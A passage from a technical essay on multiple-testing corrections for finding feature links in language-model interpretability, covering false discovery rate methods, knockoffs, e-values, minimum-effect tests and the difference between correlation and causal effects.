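These results concern one circuit at a time. With a million candidates, the capital would have to reach 20 million instead of 20. Asiaee limits λ to between −0.5 and 0.5, so a perfect score raises the capital for m = 0.9 by at most 5%. Establishing 90% recovery would take at least 345 perfect scores, compared with 62 for a single candidate.

Asiaee considers the Bonferroni correction most wasteful in scans of individual components and proposes replacing it with false discovery rate methods based on e-values, a measure of evidence related to this betting capital. But the correction multiplies the number of runs by less than six in all of these calculations, while switching from Hoeffding to betting cut the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

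## Controlling the share of false links instead

Asiaee's suggestion would change the goal as well as the method. Under the FWER, a network with 900 real links and one false link counts as a failure, just like a network in which every link is false. The false discovery rate (FDR) distinguishes the two, because it is the expected share of false links among the links a researcher reports. If the researcher reports R links and V of them are false,

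FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

which counts the share as zero when the researcher reports nothing.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced the FDR and explained how it relates to the FWER. If no links exist, every reported link is false, so the two rates are equal. If some links are real, the FDR is smaller. Limiting the FWER to 5% therefore also limits the FDR to 5%, but the reverse does not hold. An FDR of 10% allows about 100 false links in a network of 1,000, and such a network almost certainly contains at least one false link.

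### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure uses the same search as Hochberg's step-up method, but with looser cut-offs. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at or below kα/m, and reports the first k links.

In a screen of a million links with α = 0.05, the cut-off at position 1,000 is 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 5 × 10⁻⁸ under Holm's and Hochberg's methods.

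The formula comes from a simple estimate. If the researcher tests all m candidates at level c, at most mc absent links should pass on average. If R links pass in total, then mc/R is a cautious estimate of the false share. The procedure picks the loosest level at which this estimate is no higher than α. With 1,000 reported links and α = 10%, that level is

1,000 × 0.1 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁴,

or a z-score of 3.89 instead of the 5.45 that the Bonferroni correction requires at 5%. About 100 absent links will pass at this level, which is 10% of the 1,000.

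The gain depends on how many links there are to find. A researcher who reports only one link needs a p-value of at most α/m, as under the Bonferroni correction, and one who reports ten can use a threshold only ten times higher. The two methods therefore give similar results in a network with few links.

### Dependence between the tests

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to tests with the kind of positive dependence that also makes Hochberg's procedure valid. One-sided tests on jointly normal statistics meet this condition if none of their correlations is negative.

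An ablation screen may not meet this condition. For example, if ablating A tends to lower C on the prompts where it raises B, the estimated effects on B and C are negatively correlated. The condition also isn't guaranteed to hold for two-sided tests, which most screens would use.

In the earlier example of two absent links, Hochberg's procedure had an FWER of 7.5%. With only two tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same cut-offs, so it also reports a false link 7.5% of the time. Since neither link is real, any link reported is false, and the FDR is 7.5% instead of the intended 5%.

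Benjamini and Yekutieli's second procedure is valid under any dependence. It divides α by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This factor is 1.5 for two tests, which is exactly the excess in the example, and about 14.4 for a million tests. With 1,000 reported links at 10%, it lowers the cut-off from 10⁻⁴ to about 7 × 10⁻⁶ and raises the required z-score from 3.89 to 4.50.

That is still easier to reach than 5.45, but at the same α the Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off is looser than the Bonferroni level only from the 15th position in the list onwards. A researcher who expects to find fewer than 15 links would do better with the Bonferroni correction, which also controls the FDR under any dependence.

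### What the average can hide

The FDR is an average over repeated screens, so controlling it does not limit the share of false links in any one screen. The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* illustrate this with m copies of one test of a true null hypothesis. The copies pass or fail together, so at a level of 5%, the researcher reports nothing in 95% of screens and m false results in the other 5%. The FDR is 5%, even though every result the researcher reports is false.

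The share of false links in a single screen can also be far from the average when a network has many real links. Suppose 1,000 real links are strong enough to pass every time, and the other 999,000 candidates form 111 independent groups of 9,000 identical tests. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%, about eight in nine screens would contain no false links, and the rest would contain at least 9,000 alongside the 1,000 real ones. A researcher usually runs only one screen, so could get either result. These groups are unrealistically large, but near-copies of features do produce clusters of errors. If the tests were independent, a list of 1,000 links would usually have a false share between 8% and 12%.

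The average can also hide false links concentrated in one part of a list. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reported links connect a feature to a near-copy of itself in the next layer. These links loosen the cut-off to 10⁻⁴ for every other candidate. If no other links exist, the remaining 100 are all false, and they are the ones a researcher would find most interesting. The FDR guarantee applies only to the full list, whereas FWER control also holds for any part selected afterwards. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the near-copy links in a separate family before testing.

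### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values. They are artificial copies of the variables under study that serve as a control group. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, describe the standard setting, where a researcher wants to know which of p features help to predict an outcome Y. For each feature, the null hypothesis is that it carries no information about Y beyond what the other features provide.

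The researcher first generates a copy of every feature without looking at Y. The copies must imitate the originals so well that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The rest of the procedure works as follows:

1. Fit one model that predicts Y from all the originals and all the copies.
2. For each feature j, calculate Wⱼ, the absolute weight of the original minus the absolute weight of its copy.
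3. For a possible threshold t, count the features with Wⱼ ≤ −t. A feature that satisfies the null hypothesis is equally likely to beat its copy or lose to it by any given margin, so this count estimates how many features with Wⱼ ≥ t are false discoveries.
4. Choose the smallest t for which (1 + the number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (the number with Wⱼ ≥ t) is at most α, and select every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t.

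Statisticians call this version knockoff+. The added 1 is necessary for exact control of the FDR, but it also sets a minimum number of selections. Even if no copy beats its original, the ratio is 1/R, so the researcher must select at least 1/α features (10 at α = 10%, 20 at 5%) or none. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) points out that knockoffs may therefore select nothing even when several p-values are well below the Bonferroni level.

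### Knockoffs applied to SAE latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar used knockoff+ to look for latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation from one SAE with 32,768 latents. The predictive model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. At a target FDR of 10%, the procedure selected 129 of the 512 latents.

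The guarantee depends on the quality of the copies. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same estimated correlations as the latents, although the study lists not assuming normality among its advantages. SAE latents are far from normal, since they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A normally distributed copy can be negative and is almost never zero, so it is easy to tell from the original.

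The swapping condition therefore fails, and the true FDR could be above or below 10%. One could test this by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few dozen known latents, and counting how many other latents the procedure selects. The study reports no such check.

Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the latents carry no information relevant to the task. This does not follow, even if the copies are perfect:

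- **Limited power.** FDR control limits false selections and places no limit on missed ones. A weak but real association can easily fall below the threshold. Strong correlations between latents make this worse, because each copy must then closely resemble its original.
- **Redundancy.** If two latents are identical, neither adds anything once the other is known. Both satisfy the null hypothesis, even if both track sentiment perfectly.

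The published numbers give a slight hint that knockoff+ missed some latents. Of the 383 latents it did not select, 203 had a positive W and 180 had a zero or negative W. At most 11 of those 180 had a W at or below −0.158, the negative of the selection threshold, because otherwise knockoff+ could not have selected 129 latents. That leaves between 169 and 180 latents with a zero or negative W to compare with the 203 positive ones. Pure noise would give roughly equal numbers of positive and negative values. But the excess of positive values is small, and the flawed copies could also have caused it.

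Even irrelevant latents can have very negative values of W by chance, and the method relies on this to estimate its errors. The most negative values therefore need not be signs of misleading latents, although Enkhbayar interprets them that way. The FDR is an average over repetitions, so the result does not support Enkhbayar's claim that "at most 10%" of these particular 129 latents are false. A selected latent may also have little causal effect on the model's output. Enkhbayar acknowledges this, and in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show it in four other models.

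Different random copies can lead to different selections, and Enkhbayar used one random seed. Ren and Barber address this problem by repeating the procedure with many sets of copies, scoring each selected feature in each run, and averaging the scores. The score is higher in runs with fewer apparent false discoveries. Averaging makes the selection much more stable and still controls the FDR.

### Knockoffs for links in a network

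In *False Discovery Rates in Biological Networks*, Yu, Kaufmann and Lederer (2021) applied the idea to links. They measured each link by its partial correlation, the correlation between two nodes after accounting for all the others. They generated a fake partial correlation for every pair, drawn from the distribution expected when there is no link, instead of copying nodes. They compared the real values with the fake ones across the whole network.

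In simulations with 200 or 400 nodes, the actual FDR was almost always at or below the target. Yu and colleagues prove exact control using the added 1 and assuming that two nodes are correlated only if they have a direct link. That assumption fails in most networks, where nodes also correlate through chains of links. They still recommend leaving out the added 1 because this increases power.

The method needs normally distributed data and more observations than nodes, so it would work poorly on sparse features. The links it finds also have no direction. Ablations already give a p-value for each directed link, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can use these p-values directly.

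### E-values and the e-BH rule

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if that hypothesis holds. The betting capital in Asiaee's method is an example, since a fair bet does not increase the expected capital. A single null hypothesis can be rejected at level α if its e-value is at least 1/α, so a test at the 5% level needs an e-value of at least 20.

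Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their rule, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last position k at which the e-value is at least m/(αk). The researcher reports the links up to that position. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) notes that this is the same as applying the original procedure to the reciprocals of the e-values.

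Unlike the original, e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence, and the proof takes only a few lines. If the researcher reports R links, each has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so for each reported link i,

1/R ≤ α · eᵢ / m.

Adding this up over the V false links gives

V/R ≤ (α/m) · Σ eᵢ, summed over all the absent links.

Each eᵢ in the sum has an expected value of at most 1, and expected values add however the eᵢ depend on each other. The FDR is therefore at most α · m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of absent links.

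The e-BH procedure has lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that its actual FDR is often much lower than the target. Reporting 1,000 links at a target FDR of 10% requires each e-value to be at least 10,000. An e-value can be built by dividing the probability of the data under a chosen effect size by its probability under no effect, averaging over the two possible directions. For a normally distributed estimate, this e-value reaches 10,000 only at a z-score of about 4.45, even with the best choice of effect size. That is close to the 4.50 required by the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure and well above the 3.89 required by the original Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

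E-values are also easy to combine. The average of several e-values for the same null hypothesis is itself an e-value, no matter how they depend on one another, while an average of p-values is not generally a valid p-value. A researcher who tests the same link on five overlapping sets of prompts can therefore average the five e-values into one.

### Six features from 89 candidates

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML *Hypothesis Testing Workshop*, 2026) applied e-BH to ablations of SAE features in GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. For each of 89 candidate features, Khera compared runs with and without the feature and built up an e-value from the differences. At a target FDR of 5%, e-BH selected six features, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task.

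Each of the six selected e-values had to be at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. The seventh-largest must have been below 254, or e-BH would have selected seven. In a separate synthetic task with known answers, the method made no false selections in ten runs. This is consistent with FDR control and also with the rule being stricter than necessary.

Model-X knockoffs with normally distributed copies selected no features on the same GPT-2 data. If Khera used knockoff+, we can infer little from this about the evidence for the six features. At 5%, knockoff+ must select at least 20 features or none, so it could not have selected six on their own, however strong they were. A version without the added 1 could have selected six, but it would not guarantee an FDR of 5%. The copies also had the same problem as Enkhbayar's, and the two methods test different hypotheses, since knockoffs test for associations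 while Khera's e-values measure the effects of ablation.

Khera also states that researchers can stop at any sample size without raising the error rate. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) identifies the condition this requires, which is that each e-value must remain valid even when the decision to stop uses data from other features. An e-value that grows over time may be valid only when that decision uses its own past data.

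Suppose a researcher tests feature B on 500 prompts and then tests feature A on the same prompts. If the two features have related effects, the results for B help predict A's next results, so the researcher could stop testing A just before its evidence is likely to weaken. Testing all the features on each prompt before moving on prevents this, provided that the prompts are independent and every bet uses only earlier results. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) likewise requires every e-value to be valid with respect to one shared record of past data.

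### Which error rate fits which claim

A claim about a specific path through the model is true only if every link in the path is real. As a rough illustration, if each link were independently real with probability 0.9, all the links would be real in only 59% of five-link paths and 35% of ten-link paths. The true probability depends on the path, since links far beyond the cut-off are much more likely to be real than those just past it. The probability may also be lower if the researcher chose the path because it was surprising.

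The same applies to an audit. If an auditor wrongly concludes that a feature representing an applicant's nationality affects a loan decision, it does not help that 90% of the other links in the report are real. FWER control suits both cases. It also suits claims about highly connected features, because sampling errors can cluster around one ablated feature and make it look like a hub.

A list of leads for further experiments can tolerate some false links. In *Bootstrap Inference for Network Construction*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2013) built a gene network from 414 breast cancer tumours to identify strong links and well-connected genes that might deserve follow-up, so they controlled the FDR of the links. Their method repeats the network search on resampled data and records how often each link appears. To estimate how many false links appear at each frequency, it fits a curve to the lower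 frequencies, where nearly all the links are false, and extends it to the higher ones.

Interpretability researchers could try the same approach with circuits. Méloux and colleagues have already produced the kind of data it needs by repeating their circuit search on 100 redrawn datasets. But the method only estimates the FDR and doesn't guarantee a limit on it, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the extended curve.

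Some rules fall between the two goals. A researcher who can accept up to k false links in the whole network can test each candidate at level (k + 1)α/m. By Markov's inequality, the probability of more than k false links is then at most α, however the tests depend on one another. With α = 5% and a million candidates, allowing up to nine false links gives a per-test level of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Unlike FDR control, this rule does not allow more false links when the network contains more real ones.

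The table compares these options for a million independent tests. It assumes 1,125 real links, each with an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and 2,240 prompts.

| Method | Required z-score | Real links found | Expected false links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% | 5.45 | 266 | 0.05 |
| Up to nine false links, 5% | 5.03 | 433 | 0.5 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | 4.59 | 626 | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 1% | 4.50 | 665 | 7 |
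| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 3.89 | 900 | 100 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 10% finds more than three times as many real links as the Bonferroni correction, but it also accepts 100 false ones. Lowering the target to 1% removes 93 of the false links and loses 235 real ones, which may be worthwhile if each follow-up experiment takes a lot of work.

The choice matters less in small families. With 89 candidates and six discoveries at 5%, the required z-score is 3.45 under the Bonferroni correction and 2.93 under Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni would require only about 30% more prompts, so a study of that size can often run enough to control the FWER.

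A researcher can also use both error rates in turn, first controlling the FDR to produce a list and then testing a path from that list on fresh prompts. To claim that all five links in one chosen path are real, the researcher needs each link to pass only at the 0.05 level, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim. For links with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations and independent tests, about 1,350 fresh prompts would give an 80% chance that all five pass. If the researcher tests ten paths and reports whichever ones pass, the level for each link falls to 0.005.

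## What it means for there to be no link

Every error rate so far counts false links, and a link is false only if its null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis has been that ablating feature A changes feature B by exactly zero on average. If that is almost never true, the Bonferroni correction controls an error that can rarely occur. Most of the reported links may then make no practical difference, even if none of them is false.

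### Why effects are rarely exactly zero

An SAE for GPT-2 Small may have 24,576 features, but their directions share a space of 768 dimensions, so at most 768 of them can be perpendicular to one another. Two random directions in that space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.03. When a feature writes along its own direction, it therefore slightly shifts the input of almost every later feature. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats these unintended connections as a central issue for describing a model's circuits in general and not just on one example. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), better features would not remove them, because the weights between features are in superposition too.

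Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, rewrote a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as 331 million "virtual weights", each describing the direct influence of one token, position or feature on another part of the computation. They estimated how much removing each weight would change the model's output probabilities, averaged over 537 million tokens. The estimate was above zero for 95% of the weights, and there was no clear gap between weights that matter and weights that don't.

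One of these weights runs from the token "IN" to the output "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight affects the output about a thousand times less than the most effective weights from the same token, and its small effect makes the predictions worse. A test with enough data would still correctly detect this link.

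Some effects are exactly zero. If B is far below its activation threshold, a small shift in its input leaves B at zero. Turner and colleagues recall that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

### Four meanings of "no link"

| Meaning of "no link from A to B" | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No computational path leads from A to B | A path in the model's architecture |
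| A has zero effect on B on every input | One prompt on which ablating A changes B |
| The mean effect is zero over a population of prompts | A significant result in an ordinary test |
| The mean effect is too small to matter | A significant result in a test against a stated minimum |

Each statement implies the ones below it. Evidence of a non-zero mean therefore refutes the first three but leaves the fourth open.

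One meaning of "no link" is that the network has no path from one feature to the other. A researcher can check this without running any prompts. A feature cannot affect earlier layers or, in a model like GPT-2, earlier tokens. Almost all other pairs have a path between them, except in models trained with most of their weights forced to zero.

"No link" can mean that A has zero effect on B on every input. A single prompt on which B changes by more than rounding error is enough to refute this, but no sample can prove it. If B stays the same on all of 3,960 randomly chosen prompts, the researcher can conclude, at the confidence level that a million-link screen requires, only that A affects B on fewer than about 0.4% of prompts.

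**Zero mean effect** is the hypothesis that the t-test checks. It can be true even when A strongly affects B, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose ablating A raises B by 1 on every prompt containing code and lowers it by 1 on every prompt containing news. If the two kinds are equally common, the mean is zero, and a valid test will rarely report the link however many prompts the researcher runs. With 60% code and 40% news, the same model has a mean effect of 0.2, and about 950 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the link at the million-link threshold.

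Turner and colleagues observed something similar when they measured how removing a virtual weight changes the model's loss, the error that training minimises. A single weight typically lowered the loss on some tokens and raised it on others, even when it clearly lowered the loss on average. A researcher who suspects cancellation can test code and news separately, but must choose the categories in advance and count the extra tests in the family. Testing the average squared change would also reveal opposite effects, but this average is zero only if A never affects B, so the problem of tiny effects returns.

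If "no link" means an effect too small to matter, the researcher has to set the threshold. Without one, a larger sample can make the network of links less informative by adding links for negligible effects.

### The paradox of larger samples

*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes this problem for SAE features, but it studies randomised trials rather than links inside a model. Researchers treat some subjects, photograph or film all of them, and pass the images through a pretrained vision model and an SAE. They then test every SAE latent, or "code", for a difference between treated and untreated subjects.

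Even if the treatment affects only one behaviour, such as grooming among ants, it has a small effect on many codes that mainly represent something else, because those codes also respond weakly to grooming. Mencattini and colleagues call this leakage and prove that, as the sample grows, the probability of reporting every code with leakage above any fixed size approaches 1, even with a Bonferroni correction.

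The proof compares two rates of growth. If the treatment changes a code by τ and the code's standard deviation is σ, the test statistic is centred on a value proportional to

√n · τ/σ.

The Bonferroni cut-off for m tests is roughly √(2 log m), which doesn't depend on the sample size n. Any nonzero effect therefore passes it once n is large enough.

The same argument applies to ablations. In the running example, a link with a mean effect of 0.01 standard deviations has an even chance of passing the cut-off of 5.45 with about 297,000 prompts, when 0.01√n = 5.45. With a million prompts, its expected z-score is 10. The Bonferroni cut-off would be that high only if the family had about 3 × 10²¹ tests.

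If all million links had effects of this size, the researcher would report about half with 297,000 prompts and nearly all with a million. The FWER would be zero throughout, because no null hypothesis would be true. A stricter α would only raise the number of prompts needed to report nearly all the links.

A second theorem covers the case where the sample is fixed and the treatment gets stronger. The leaked effects grow with the treatment while the cut-off stays the same, so all of them eventually exceed it. This result doesn't carry over directly to ablations, because the researcher measures the change in B on each prompt. Doubling the intervention roughly doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of that change, so the t-statistic stays about the same.

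Hait (2026) shows more generally, in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, that as the sample grows, the proportion of negligible effects among significant findings approaches their proportion among all non-zero effects, whatever the significance level. Significance can be most informative at intermediate sample sizes. The table illustrates this with a fixed threshold of 5.45 for a screen in which 1,000 links have an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and the other 999,000 have an effect of 0.01.

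| Prompts | Reported links with effect 0.3 | Reported links with effect 0.01 | Share of reported links with effect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3,960 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

Current intervention studies use at most a few hundred prompts, far too few for this problem to arise. But running prompts through a small model takes little computation, so a researcher who follows the usual advice to collect more data could encounter it.

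### Neural Effect Search

Mencattini and colleagues propose an algorithm, Neural Effect Search, that tries to report one code for each thing the treatment really changes. It works as follows:

1. Test every code that is not yet selected, and keep those with a p-value below α/m, where m is the number of codes tested.
2. If no code passes, stop. Otherwise, select only the code with the largest estimated effect.
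3. Divide the subjects into groups by their values on the selected codes, for example above or below the median, ignoring who received the treatment.
4. Within each group, compare treated and untreated subjects on every remaining code. Average the differences over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.
5. Return to step 1, using these adjusted differences.

If a code responds to the treatment only because of grooming, treated and untreated subjects that groom equally often should not differ on that code. The first selected code serves as a measure of grooming.

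Dividing subjects at the median does this only roughly. In the paper's numerical illustration, one code carries the whole effect, and every other code equals 1% of that code plus noise. If the treatment raises the main code by one standard deviation, about 37% of the leaked difference remains within the two groups. The leaked codes would become significant again with about nine times as many subjects as before the split. The full algorithm therefore also uses regression to subtract the part of each remaining code that the selected codes predict. In the illustration, this removes the rest of the leakage because the relationship is linear.

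Mencattini and colleagues tested the algorithm in semi-synthetic trials on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 face photos labeled for 40 attributes. They simulated a treatment that made people more likely to wear glasses and hats, and gave each simulated person a real photo with matching attributes. The SAE had 9,216 codes. The correct answer was two of them, the best single predictor of glasses and the best single predictor of hats.

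As the sample or the effect grew, all methods found both codes, but the precision of ordinary t-tests, the Bonferroni correction and FDR control fell sharply, while Neural Effect Search stayed precise. The other methods did poorly even when the researchers kept only each method's two strongest codes, because the second was often another code that responded to the first attribute. With no treatment effect, Bonferroni and FDR control yielded essentially no findings, so both corrections prevented chance findings as intended.

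The scoring somewhat favours the new algorithm. Several codes predicted glasses moderately well, but only the best one counted as correct. Reporting one of the others is redundant, but it isn't a false positive of the kind the Bonferroni correction controls.

Mencattini and colleagues also used videos from a real experiment in which biologists exposed ants to either a treatment or a control substance. There were only 44 videos and 4,608 codes, so they ran the algorithm without the Bonferroni correction. It selected two codes. One was the best predictor of grooming among all 4,608, and earlier studies with hand-labelled videos had already found that the treatment affected grooming. They attribute the selection of the other code to an accidental imbalance in the small experiment.

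The match with grooming is encouraging, but selecting a code is weak evidence by itself. At the 0.05 level, about 230 of the 4,608 codes would pass the first round by chance if the treatment had no effect. The search also stopped after two codes, which is odd because a similar number should have passed by chance in the next round. The tests may have been strongly dependent, or they may have become too conservative once the algorithm had divided the 44 videos into several groups.

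### What the algorithm guarantees across rounds

The paper's appendix states that the FWER and FDR of the whole procedure approach zero as the sample grows. This cannot be right if α stays fixed. When the treatment has no effect, the algorithm is a single Bonferroni screen, and with independent tests at α = 0.05 it makes a false selection about 4.9% of the time at any sample size. When there are real effects, the same risk arises in the last round, after the algorithm has found all of them. The proof shows that the remaining test statistics stay bounded, but they can still exceed a fixed cut-off by chance. Under the paper's other assumptions, the FWER in large samples is therefore at most about α. It approaches zero only if the researcher lowers α towards zero as the sample grows, slowly enough that the algorithm still detects real effects.

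A guarantee is harder to give for a sample of ordinary size. Each round corrects for the codes it tests, but the earlier rounds used the same data to decide how to group the subjects. The grouping can also create false effects. Treated and untreated subjects that groom equally often may differ in other ways because the treatment changed how often the treated ones groom. The proof assumes that this bias is small and disappears once the algorithm has found every real effect.

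A researcher could solve the first problem by limiting the algorithm to K rounds, using fresh data in each round and testing at α/K divided by the number of codes. The union bound then limits the FWER to α, although the bias from grouping would remain. Applying the algorithm to links would also change the hypothesis from whether A affects B at all to whether it does so beyond its effect on the features already selected.

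### Testing against a minimum effect

A more direct solution is to choose a minimum effect size Δ and test the null hypothesis that the mean effect is between −Δ and Δ. A significant result then means the effect is larger than Δ in magnitude. Hait traces this approach to Hodges and Lehmann, who distinguished statistical from "material" significance in 1954.

For a link from A to B, the test statistic is

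z = (|mean of d| − Δ) / (s/√n),

where d is again the change in B and s its standard deviation. With a million links, the researcher reports the link if z is at least 5.33. This is slightly below 5.45 because a link with a true effect of +Δ can realistically produce a false report only on the positive side, provided Δ is at least one standard error.

Suppose the mean change is −0.03, the standard deviation s is 0.15, and the minimum size for a change to count as a link is 0.015. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0047. The ordinary z-score, which measures the change against zero, is −6.3 and passes the million-link threshold. The z-score against the minimum is 3.2, which does not pass. With 4,000 prompts, the z-score against the minimum rises to 6.3, and the researcher can report the link.

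The Bonferroni proof still works because each p-value is valid for any mean effect between −Δ and Δ. The probability of reporting even one link at or below the minimum is therefore at most 5%. If Δ is 0.1 standard deviations, the 999,000 weak links in the earlier table now satisfy the null hypothesis, and more data makes them less likely to pass the test.

Testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum takes more data than testing whether it differs from zero. With a minimum of 0.1 standard deviations, detecting an effect of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 3,800 prompts, compared with 990 for a test against zero. Links just above the minimum are the hardest to detect, and an effect of 0.11 would take about 380,000 prompts.

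A link can fail this test because the sample is too small, even if its effect is not negligible. To show that a link is negligible, the researcher must reject two hypotheses, that the effect is at least Δ and that it is at most −Δ. Hemerik explains that this pair needs no correction, because at most one of the two can be true. The researcher still has to correct for the number of links. With a million links and Δ set to 0.1 standard deviations, the researcher needs about 4,370 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that a link with no effect is negligible. With fewer than about 2,840 prompts, no result could show that any link is negligible.

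### Choosing the minimum

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises researchers to choose and justify the minimum on practical grounds before seeing the data. For features, this means asking how large a change in B would alter something the researcher cares about, such as the model's answer.

The minimum effect that counts as a link should be set in B's own units or as a fraction of its usual activation. A minimum set in standard deviations of the change can be misleading, because an ablation that lowers B by 0.001 on nearly every prompt may have a large standardised effect even though the change is too small to matter. Kendiukhov's cut-off of 0.5 is standardised in this way. It also applies to the estimated effect, so a link that only just passes may well have a true effect below 0.5.

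Turner and colleagues derived possible minimum effects from their model's overall performance. A model that guessed every token with equal probability would have a loss of 8.32, and theirs had a loss of 3.38. Dividing the difference of 4.94 among the 331 million virtual weights gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per weight. They compared this and larger values with 95% confidence intervals for a random sample of 7,765 weights, and classified each weight as helpful, harmful, practically zero or uncertain. They did not correct the intervals for multiple comparisons, so about 390 would be expected to miss the true value. A Bonferroni correction would make the intervals 2.3 times as wide.

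An equal share may be a poor guide to importance when effects vary so much. Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit from helpful weights, and 13.6% account for 99%. Many negligible effects can also add up. If 1,000 features each change B by 0.01 in the same direction and the effects are additive, ablating all of them changes B by 10.

A researcher can check for this by removing all the links below a proposed minimum at once. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only about 0.01, but removing 85% raised it by 0.07. A researcher who uses this check to choose the minimum should run the final test on different prompts.

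The sample size also limits how small a useful minimum can be. Hait measures the minimum in standard errors, which for a mean effect gives λ = Δ√n/s. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 standard deviations and the researcher only wants to distinguish effects of at most 0.005 from effects of at least 0.015. With 3,960 prompts, λ is 0.63, and Hait's bound implies that the worst-case probabilities of the two possible errors sum to at least 0.75 for any method. A method that ignores the data and always gives the same answer has a sum of 1. If the minimum and margins are ten times as large, the bound falls to about 0.002. These figures are for a single link, before any correction.

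### Intervals instead of tests

One could also argue that researchers should report the size of every effect and skip the tests. If almost every effect differs from zero, a test against zero tells them little, while a confidence interval shows how large the effect might be. For a million links, the Bonferroni-corrected interval is

mean of d ± 5.45 · s/√n.

By the union bound, there is at least a 95% chance that all million intervals contain their true values.

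In the example with 4,000 prompts, the interval runs from −0.043 to −0.017. A reader who cares about effects larger than 0.015 in magnitude would accept this link, but it would be unresolved for a reader whose minimum is 0.02. *Contra-Analysis for Determining Negligible Effect Size in Scientific Research* (2023) points out that readers can apply different thresholds to the same interval without recalculating it. Because the million intervals hold simultaneously, the error guarantee holds even if a reader chooses the minimum after seeing them. Fixing the minimum beforehand is still useful because it stops a researcher from choosing the one that produces the most appealing network.

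Using these intervals raises the required z-score against a minimum from 5.33 to 5.45, so the same power takes only about 4% more prompts. However, a researcher who draws a network must still decide which links to include. Drawing only links whose intervals lie entirely beyond the minimum amounts to a slightly stricter minimum-effect test. The best option is therefore to draw the network this way and publish the estimates and standard errors for all the links, including those left out.

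Intervals for the mean also miss effects that cancel across prompts. In the example with code and news, 4,000 prompts would give an interval of about −0.09 to 0.09, even though ablating A changes B by 1 on every prompt. Publishing the standard deviation of each effect would help readers notice such links.

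## Association, total effect and direct link

A p-value or confidence interval describes the quantity the researcher measured. If that quantity is a correlation, a link can be statistically significant without being causal. If it is the effect of an ablation, the link is causal but may run through other features. An ablation can also miss a link that exists.

### A common cause

Suppose feature C drives both feature A and, in a later layer, feature B:

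A = C + noise,

B = C + separate noise.

If C and the two noise terms are normally distributed with equal variance, A and B have a correlation of 0.5. With 500 prompts, a correlation of that size has a p-value below 10⁻³². After a Bonferroni correction for the 406 billion candidates in a 28-layer model, the p-value is still below 10⁻²⁰. Yet A has no causal effect on B, so ablating A leaves B unchanged.

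Correcting for multiple tests cannot remove this link, because the null hypothesis that A and B are uncorrelated is false and rejecting it was right. The researcher makes the mistake afterwards, by drawing the correlation as an arrow from A to B.

A researcher can remove the correlation between A and B by comparing them at equal values of C, but only with an accurate measurement of C. If the SAE's latent for C captures 80% of the variance in C, a correlation of about 0.17 remains, and with about 1,050 prompts it has an even chance of passing the million-link threshold. Ablation avoids this problem because it changes A without changing C, so the researcher doesn't need to measure C or even know that it exists.

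### Total and direct effects

Suppose the features form a chain, A → B → C, with B = 0.8A and C = 0.5B. Each unit of A adds 0.4 to C, so ablating A changes C even though C depends directly only on B. The 0.4 is A's total effect on C, which adds up the effects along every route from A to C. The direct effect leaves out routes through other features in the network, and here it is zero.

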